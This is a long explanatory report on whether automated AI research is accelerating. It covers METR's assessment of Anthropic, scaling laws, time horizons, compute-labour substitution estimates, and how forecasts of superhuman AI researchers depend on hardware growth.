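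The choice of test also affects the result. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Epoch AI's full report also mentions the risk that developers train models specifically for the tests.

A model that is cheap to run may still take a lot of hardware to produce. Developers often train small models on the output of large ones, which may have been expensive to train.

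### Anthropic's doubled pace

All these studies infer the contribution of methods from finished models. METR looked inside Anthropic while the company was developing new ones. It examined the company's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared with it: test scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share.

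METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier published estimate was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer models that the company hadn't released. Mowshowitz argues that these models are important evidence, since the results from public models alone could reflect a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

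Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's researchers said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the recent speedup, but compute may still have contributed as much to each year's progress as it did before. Suppose compute supplied 60 per cent of the old pace and methods supplied 40 per cent. If the pace doubled while compute's contribution stayed the same, the contribution of methods rose from 0.4 to 1.4 times the old pace, a 3.5-fold increase. If compute had supplied 80 per cent, the contribution of methods must have risen sixfold. The larger compute's share of past progress, the more the contribution of methods must have grown.

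METR guessed that AI accounts for 80 per cent of Anthropic's speed-up. If that is right, Anthropic would now be moving at 2 times its old pace with AI's help and about 1.2 times without it. METR stressed that its guess was very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff said they mostly used the models as assistants, and that the models made few important contributions on their own.

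In informal polls, employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much. If research were going 12 times as fast, something else would have to be limiting progress to a doubling.

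METR also looked for shortages of ideas, data or compute that could stop progress within 12 months. It found no significant ones, but its assessment changed several times as more information came in, and it had little confidence in the result.

The estimated pace could be too high or too low. The index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became.

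Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Their agreement let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't public, while METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they relied on redacted material. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Readers can examine the scores but largely have to trust METR's judgment about the causes.

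### Diminishing returns and accelerating progress

Whether the pace of progress has doubled also depends on which improvements are treated as equal. On the index, a doubled pace means gaining twice as many points a year. On other measures, progress across the same models can appear to be slowing, steady or speeding up, as it can in chess depending on whether it is measured in ratings or odds.

Scaling laws give the most discouraging picture. They describe how a language model's error in predicting text falls as developers use more compute. Part of the error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict every word that a person will write. The rest falls as a power of compute:

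avoidable error = *k* × *C*^(−α)

Here *C* is the training compute, and *k* and α are constants that researchers fit to the results. If α is 0.15, a fairly typical value, ten times the compute removes 29 per cent of the avoidable error. Halving that error takes about a hundred times the compute, and halving it again takes another hundredfold increase.

Test scores rise with compute in a similar way. Epoch AI's *Compute vs accuracy* reports that above 10²⁴ operations, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond. Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase multiplies the odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro by about 2.2. At that rate, a score of 50 per cent would rise to about 69, 83 and then 91 per cent over three tenfold increases, with each adding fewer points than the last.

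METR's time horizon is usually the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model has a 50% success rate. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined tasks ranging from a few seconds of a programmer's work to research problems that take an expert eight hours, then estimated how each model's success rate declines as tasks get longer. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year.

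The next table shows all of these measures for an imaginary series of models. Compute grows fivefold a year, the error and test score follow the relationships above, and the time horizon doubles every seven months.

| Year | Training compute | Avoidable error | Test score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 1 hour |
| 1 | 5 | 0.79 | 63% | 3.3 hours |
| 2 | 25 | 0.62 | 75% | 11 hours |
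| 3 | 125 | 0.48 | 84% | 35 hours |

The error falls less in the third year than in the first, and the score rises less. But the time horizon grows by 24 hours in the third year, compared with a little over two hours in the first. The horizon doubles at a constant rate of 1.7 times a year.

Long tasks can produce this contrast because one mistake may spoil them. If a task fails when any step goes wrong, a model that makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without one. At 0.5 per cent, that rises to about 138 steps. The horizon doubles, although the score on a test of single steps rises only from 99 to 99.5 per cent.

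Real models don't fit this account very well. In the example, the horizon at 80 per cent reliability should be about a third of the horizon at 50 per cent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 50 per cent as 4 hours 49 minutes, so its horizon at 80 per cent should have been about 93 minutes, but it was only 27. The model's failures probably depend a lot on the kind of task as well as the length, and an employer who needs reliable work will see much less progress than the headline figure implies.

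The time horizon also gives a rough estimate of difficulty. If compute grew fivefold a year while the horizon grew 3.3-fold, the compute required rose as about the 1.4th power of the horizon. Effective compute, which includes a 2.8-fold annual gain from better methods, rose as about the 2.2nd power, so difficulty on this scale is polynomial.

That relationship has since changed. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's updated estimate for recent models was growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. The article projected that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback, and couldn't keep raising its share of the compute budget indefinitely. If that explanation is right, compute was still behind much of the acceleration,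 even though total training compute wasn't growing any faster than before.

Another possible explanation is that more money was spent running the models on each task. Redwood Research tested this by applying several cost limits and found that the horizon still doubled about every three months under the strictest limit.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast on three measures, but a fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no change in pace. Reasoning models arrived together with more reinforcement learning and more compute used when answering, so the comparison can't show whether the faster improvement came from a better method or a new use for hardware.

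A forecaster who had fitted the time horizon to training compute before the change would have expected the horizon to grow 3.3-fold in the following year. It grew closer to tenfold, even though growth in training compute had not sped up, at least at Anthropic. Forecasters therefore cannot reliably extend the past relationship between compute and time horizon, because the compute needed for a given horizon changes whenever developers find better methods or new ways to use their machines.

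## Whether automated AI research can speed up without more hardware

An AI company that can't get more chips can still run more automated researchers on the chips it has if its algorithms keep improving. The condition for a software-only explosion assumes that research then speeds up in proportion to their number, but this depends on how much compute the research needs for purposes other than running them.

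### Three uses for the same chips

AI companies use compute for research in three ways. They run experiments, most of which are training runs that test an idea and never become products. They use inference, which means running trained AI systems, to write code and help plan experiments. They also train the final model, which customers use and which becomes the company's next AI researcher. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. Inference for research now takes a larger share, and OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months.

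If the company can't add chips, giving more compute to one of these uses leaves less for the others. Suppose it has 100 units of compute and gives 70 to experiments, 20 to AI researchers and 10 to final training. Doubling the number of AI researchers takes 20 units from experiments, so the experimental compute per researcher falls by 64 per cent. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to run each researcher, the company can double their number without taking anything from experiments, but each researcher will have half as much compute for experiments as before.

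Final training also causes delays, because automated AI researchers don't become more capable until the company has trained a new model, which can take months. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats the shortage of experiments and the length of training runs as the two major obstacles. It finds plausible ways around both, partly because better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past.

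### Ten times the researchers

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a cost-conscious company raises its compute per researcher by roughly σ per cent.

A standard formula combines experimental compute *K* and research labour *L* into a single quantity of research effort:

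effort = (½ × *K*^ρ + ½ × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose *K* and *L* both start at 1, so effort also starts at 1. The table shows how effort changes when labour multiplies and compute stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.61 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | None |

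When σ is below 1, compute and labour are complements, and fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort however many researchers there are. There is no ceiling when σ is above 1, because compute and labour are then substitutes. Even with a ceiling, the speed-up could be large. With σ at 0.61 and labour given half the weight at the start, a laboratory could eventually do almost three years' research in one year. If labour had two-thirds of the weight at the start, the ceiling would be 5.6 years' research in one year.

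### Evidence from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They used data from between 2014 and 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each observation they estimated the number of staff *H*, the average wage *w*, the price of compute *r* and the amount of research compute *K*. If companies choose the cheapest mix of people and compute, then:

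ln(*K*/*H*) = σ × ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over these years, and compute per employee rose even faster than that relative price fell. Fitting the equation gives an elasticity of substitution of σ = 2.58, which indicates that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's second model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI model. This changes the estimate of σ drastically, to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the second model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

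The same history can support both results. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to staff and a company responds by using 380 times as much of it per employee. In the first model, the company has used the lower price to rely much more on compute. But if its largest training run has also grown 380-fold, it can't run any more full-size experiments per employee than before. In the second model, the company bought the extra compute only to maintain that number of experiments.

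Which model is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for this. If tests at a thousandth of full size predict the full-size result, a company can run a thousand useful experiments with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu assume the factor stays constant, but AI that learned more from small tests would raise it, easing the bottleneck even if σ were zero.

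The estimates also vary with the data.

| Data | σ, using raw compute | σ, using full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 2.58 is above the threshold of 1 and 0.89 is below it. The standard error on the 0.89 estimate is about 0.1, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

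Whitfill and Wu's weakest data are on research compute. They relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every company and year. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies a ratio of nine to one for the same company and year. A constant error wouldn't affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time would. The problem affects the second model most, because a fixed ratio means the number of full-size experiments never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu also warn that staff counts include people who do no research, that they had to piece together many of the wages, and that much of the variation comes from companies expanding their training runs.

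The study doesn't settle which model is right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed σ, yet doing so lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero. This leaves σ almost unknown.

The value matters a great deal for an explosion. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithmic efficiency *A* improves at the rate:

d*A*/d*t* = θ × *A*^φ × effort^λ

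Here θ is a constant, φ is below 1 if ideas get harder to find, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Once AI can replace human researchers, labour grows in proportion to *A*. If σ is above 1, effort eventually grows in proportion to *A* too, so progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling, and progress explodes only when φ is greater than 1. But if φ were greater than 1, a fixed team of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

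### The strength of the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ by asking how strongly AI currently feeds back into its own improvement. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or compute. In their basic model, it happens when:

*s* + *q* × *m* > 1

Each letter is a percentage response to a 1 per cent change. If algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent, AI capability rises by *m* per cent. If capability rises by 1 per cent, researchers improve algorithms *q* per cent faster. The remaining term, *s*, measures how existing progress directly affects the rate of further progress. It is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors because researchers find the easier ideas first.

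To use the available data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange this into a product of three numbers, which has to exceed 1:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. This means that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so one point takes about 15 per cent more efficiency.
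- The response of research to capability is the percentage increase in research effort that one more point brings.

Each point takes about 15 per cent more efficiency. Since the return to research is 1, the loop sustains itself only if each point raises research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later estimated in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came over those 16 points, each point raised research effort by about 9 per cent (ln 4 ÷ 16), a little over half of what the loop needed to sustain itself.

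Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. The figure also comes from a survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview. To reach the threshold over 16 points, AI would have had to make researchers almost 12 times as productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a gain of about that size from a newer model, but METR put very little weight on those polls.

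Uncertainty about the return to research could also reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. That would raise the return to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. But research inputs have probably grown faster since companies began using so many AI agents, which would lower the return. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies the effect of capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part of the model and doesn't rule out a substantial acceleration.

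The calculation gives the loop's average strength since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the loop is getting stronger. Because the question is about fixed hardware, the calculation leaves out the economic feedback in their fuller model, in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips, so the result isn't a forecast of overall AI progress.

An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose a model spends half its compute on each of two processes, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce the compute that process needs to almost nothing, the model as a whole becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People who had worked on the same problem spent about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents found their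 first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it is only weak evidence of how quickly returns may diminish.

Some algorithms work much better than their rivals only in large training runs, so discoveries made on fixed hardware might be less valuable than past ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many such algorithms because they expected to have more compute. Researchers who knew they couldn't get more would have reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

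### Doing more tasks and doing them cheaply

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two effects that other models combine. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, research has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. A company that improves only capability has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. A software explosion therefore needs a return above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

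The return on efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at a rate of 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold annually) and research staff at 0.86 (about 2.4-fold), which gives a return of 1.07.

The return on capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizon:

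return on capability = (*k* × *s* × *h*) / ((1 − σ) × *g*)

Here *h* is the growth rate of the time horizon (central value 1.93), *s* is the share of that growth that comes from better software (0.46), and *g* is the growth rate of research staff (0.86). *k* describes how quickly long tasks become rare (1.31), and σ now measures how easily one research task can substitute for another (0.61). These central values give a return of about 3.45. With *k* at 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.

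Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so progress explodes | 49% |
| Only efficiency falls short | 37% |
| Only capability falls short | 7% |
| Both fall short | 7% |

Tadepalli points out that the 49 per cent is not a probability of an explosion, because the ranges come from sparse historical data. The calculation is more useful for identifying what researchers need to measure. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the result, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

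That growth rate is an average of four estimates, with half the weight on the falling price of running open models. The return on efficiency would rise to 1.36 using the price estimate alone, and fall to about 0.1 using only the algorithmic gains that don't depend on larger training runs. The lower figure may be more relevant if hardware is fixed, but it covers the years up to 2023 and concerns the cost of training models, while Tadepalli's model concerns the cost of running them.

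The estimate of *k* comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. The longest took people 18.5 hours, while research projects often take months. Including tasks between one and four hours lowers *k* to 0.52, but the return on capability would still be about 1.4.

A more serious omission from the model is experimental compute, which Tadepalli acknowledges as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. According to a calculation in Tadepalli's appendix, counting it among the inputs behind past progress raises their growth rate from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year. The return on efficiency then falls from 1.07 to 0.80. With fixed hardware, the return may be lower still, because experimental compute would no longer grow with the number of researchers. But the model also excludes full automation and treats AI that is better than any human at a task as merely more efficient, so it may underestimate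 what much more capable researchers could do.

Both 2026 papers estimate the return on research by dividing growth in efficiency by growth in research inputs, and they get about 1 because the two grew at similar rates. Earlier estimates that Tadepalli collects range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. None of these estimates comes from a period when the number of researchers multiplied while compute stayed constant, so they can't show how much of the progress would have happened without the extra hardware.

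### The case for a weak loop

In September 2026, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop that weak would mean that AI progress between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, instead of four times. So if the model's other numbers are right, much of the disagreement is about how far to believe staff who say AI has made them much faster.

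Naam's evidence is mostly from inside OpenAI. In the first seven months of 2026, its models completed without human help 86 per cent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and 80 per cent of those that would take about 15 minutes. METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could succeed on 80 per cent of coding tasks that would take a person three hours. The models and tasks are different, but the gap is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a measure of how much research AI can do alone.

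Naam reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that, per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text its models process) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relationship continued, doubling the number of experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens. But the number of experiments is a poor measure of research output if compute is the bottleneck. A company with fixed compute can't run many more experiments of the same size, so extra AI labour has to increase output by making the experiments better.

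Naam argues that running more agents in parallel mainly helps to solve many problems quickly, and helps much less with problems that are too hard for one agent. He thinks self-improvement will need conceptual breakthroughs to sustain itself, and doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would keep making them. He notes that about 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, but objects that we can't tell from this number how much each additional agent contributed. The result still makes it hard to maintain that large groups of agents can't solve hard problems, though a mathematical proof takes far less experimental compute than a new way of training AI.

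Noahpinion reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last, even though progress has accelerated. They also estimate a model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Rising costs alone don't rule out an intelligence explosion, but they make companies less likely to sustain the current pace on a fixed budget. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that this kind of friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, even if AI is central to its own development.

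A shortage of training data could also slow progress, since better data may explain much of what looks like algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues think that removing bad text from training sets helps only once. But developers can keep producing exercises for reinforcement learning, and AI could help write them. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many exercises as exist today.

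Training AI on exercises should work best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It will be harder where the answer depends on a physical experiment or human judgment, so AI might become much better at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at other work. This training also takes compute, so a company with fixed hardware couldn't use tens of thousands of times as many exercises unless each took far less compute.

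### Getting more from each experiment

AI could relieve a compute bottleneck by choosing better experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of how well its models and human researchers make decisions in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

The comparison doesn't measure how much compute AI could save by choosing better experiments, but the saving could be large. Suppose only one experiment in ten leads to an improvement. If AI raised that to one in five, the same chips would produce twice as many improvements. If hardware kept getting cheaper at its long-run rate, a company would have to wait about two and a half years to get the same benefit from better chips. There is a limit to how much compute better choices can save, though. In this example,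 the gain can't exceed tenfold, because every experiment would then succeed.

AI has done badly when left to run a whole research project. In R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, agents running mainly on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to investigate the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents ran hundreds of experiments but struggled to decide which ideas deserved a week of compute and kept following unpromising ones. Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic's comparison used a different model. Still, making a good decision at one point in a project is probably easier than running the whole project.

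Anthropic's figures on its own research support the same conclusion. According to Naam, Anthropic's models collaborate on or lead more than 90 per cent of research and development tasks, but the company reports no cases in which they completed a task autonomously.

The remaining human work limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a researcher spends no time on the tasks that AI completes and as long as before on the ones it fails. If AI completes half of the work, the researcher gets through twice as many tasks. At 86 per cent, OpenAI's success rate on its shortest tasks, the researcher gets through about seven times as many (1 ÷ 0.14). Partial help would raise these numbers, and time spent checking the AI's work would lower them. Under these assumptions, a tenfold increase would require AI to complete 90 per cent of the work alone, including many of the longer tasks, on which it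 fails more often.

Patel expects AI to progress as quickly in AI research as it did in mathematics, because people can check many of the field's results and AI can practise on them. He estimates that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human, because it would work faster and never stop. In the earlier formula, 50 times the labour on fixed compute produces 19 times the research effort if σ is 2.58, but only 2.6 times if σ is 0.61. Even if Patel is right about the automated researchers, he could be wrong about how much they would speed up research.

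### An experiment that could settle it

It would be most informative to observe how research output changes when labour multiplies but compute stays fixed. Anthropic's recent acceleration doesn't show this, because the company's compute was growing throughout. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, and suggest using AI agents as the extra labour to reduce the cost.

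Agents would also allow a much larger increase in labour. With ten times the labour, the formula predicts 2.1 times the research effort if σ is 0.61 and 4.6 times if σ is 2.58. An experiment with a few teams might not detect that difference. With a hundred times the labour, the predictions are 2.7 and 35 times, which would be easy to tell apart.

To test the need for compute, the experiment would require agents good enough to replace researchers. Otherwise, it would measure the agents' ability. It would also have to continue after the agents had found the easy improvements, because METR's agents also did well at first. The company would then have to check whether the improvements still worked in a full-size training run. If they did, and output kept rising with labour, fixed hardware would not prevent a large acceleration. If output levelled off and teams with more compute did much better,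 hardware growth would continue to limit the speed of automated research.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would only be guesses, but companies could publish them without revealing their methods.

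## How much current forecasts depend on hardware growth

Changing the assumed growth of computing power in a forecast, and seeing how far the date moves, directly tests how much the forecast depends on hardware. In the clearest published test, a slowdown in compute from about 2028 delays some milestones by two years and others by seven. But many of the forecasts debated in November 2026 are for 2027, and those had just moved by several years for reasons mostly unrelated to hardware.

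### From compute to a date

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, published a compute-centric model that combined the biological anchors approach with automated research. It starts from the effective compute that AI would need to do all cognitive work. In the model, AI gradually takes over tasks as it approaches that level, and its work speeds up progress in chips and algorithms.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses a similar method. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the group's model as of August. The model uses projections of compute and human research staff, among other inputs, to calculate how fast algorithms improve and how much effective compute the leading company has. It then converts effective compute into a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming that every tenfold increase adds the same number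 of points. In August the leading score was 161 and was rising by about 15 points a year.

The group then estimates how much effective compute each milestone needs. The first milestone is an "automated coder", AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody has built one, so the group estimates the requirement by extending one of three trends: METR's time horizon, AI companies' revenue, or coding uplift (how many times faster programmers work with AI).

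The group prefers to forecast from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, estimated in August that the uplift was 2. He thought the gain (the uplift minus 1) was doubling every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. In a simplified version of the method, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

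That calculation doesn't include compute. In the full model, uplift depends on effective compute, so slower hardware growth would delay the milestone. The full model also includes feedback in which effective compute grows faster as AI does more of the coding and gets better at choosing experiments. The August version was the first to account for the time it takes to train models with the new algorithms, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower.

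In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their group's forecasts on 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. They calculated from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance by November. They therefore kept the model unchanged but discarded every simulated future that didn't match this speedup. In half of those that remained, a "superhuman AI researcher" arrives by February 2027. This is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

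That date deserves little weight by itself because it comes from the few simulations that happened to fit one very uncertain estimate. The group investigated why its model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. It also extended several trends directly.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
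| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first four methods extend recent trends, which already include any help from growing compute. The group also used a simple model by Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if a software-only explosion is possible.

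All the group's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that TED-AI, their name for AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

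The filtered model reached its earlier date without any new assumption about hardware. A year earlier, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group had come to expect less help from AI before that point. The group therefore moved its dates by several years in each direction within twelve months, and both times a major reason was a new estimate of how much AI speeds up research.

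### What a compute slowdown would do

According to the August update, the model can now estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. However, the update doesn't give dates for a future in which compute simply grows more slowly, and none of the methods in the November summary varies compute growth alone. This makes it hard to tell how much the AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on hardware growth.

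Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did make that change. They forecast METR's time horizon and assumed that compute contributes to it twice. Training compute makes models better directly, and experimental compute helps researchers find better algorithms. Over time, this gives:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + *m* × growth of experimental compute)

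Here γ describes how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and *m* describes how strongly algorithms respond to experiments. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. For example, if compute growth falls from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year, the horizon's doubling time rises from seven months to fourteen.

They then replaced the historical trend in OpenAI's compute with the company's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028.

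| Task length | Success rate | Returns to compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | Constant | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | Constant | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month | 80% | Constant | 7 years |
| One week | 50% | Diminishing | 7 years |

The delays are longer for harder milestones because AI reaches more of the easier ones before the slowdown begins. In the last row, each further increase in compute adds proportionately less to the time horizon. A week-long task therefore requires more compute, and more of that compute has to come after the slowdown begins.

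To check their equation, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share the same algorithms. In both families, the horizon rose at a similar rate as compute increased over about four orders of magnitude. The gains levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute, which is a reason to take the last row seriously. But two families are not much evidence, and other theories would predict the same pattern.

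The assumption about algorithms matters more. In the main calculation, researchers are never the constraint, which rules out a software-only explosion. The delays therefore apply only if compute is the bottleneck, or until such an explosion begins. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which algorithmic progress depends on human researchers, whose number grows 1.6-fold a year regardless of compute. In that version, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

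That correction would be larger if AI did the research. If compute grew fivefold a year and AI agents made total research labour grow tenfold a year, halving the growth of compute would, in the same equation, slow the horizon's growth by only about 30 per cent. This estimate assumes that labour can replace compute to a moderate degree (an elasticity of substitution of 1), but nobody has established the actual value.

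The 2029 date in the table is also outdated, because it extrapolates from the old seven-month doubling time, and recent models' horizons have doubled about twice as fast. The delays are still a useful guide to how slower compute affects early and late milestones differently.

### Near dates and distant dates

In a rough example from Noahpinion, halving the pace of AI progress would delay an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. The second delay is longer because the slower pace applies over more years.

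For hardware the contrast can be sharper, because a slowdown that starts in 2030 can't delay anything that happens before then. If growth in effective compute becomes *k* times slower in year *S*, a milestone that was due in year *D* arrives in:

*S* + *k* × (*D* − *S*)

The next table is an illustration based on growth rates from earlier sections, not the output of a forecasting model. Training compute grows fivefold a year until the start of 2030. After that, developers stop raising budgets and lengthening runs, so it grows only 1.43-fold a year. In the middle column, algorithms keep improving 2.8-fold a year even after compute growth slows. In the last column, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as in Whitfill and colleagues' main model.

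| Date if growth continues | If only compute slows | If algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 2032 | 2033 | 2039 |
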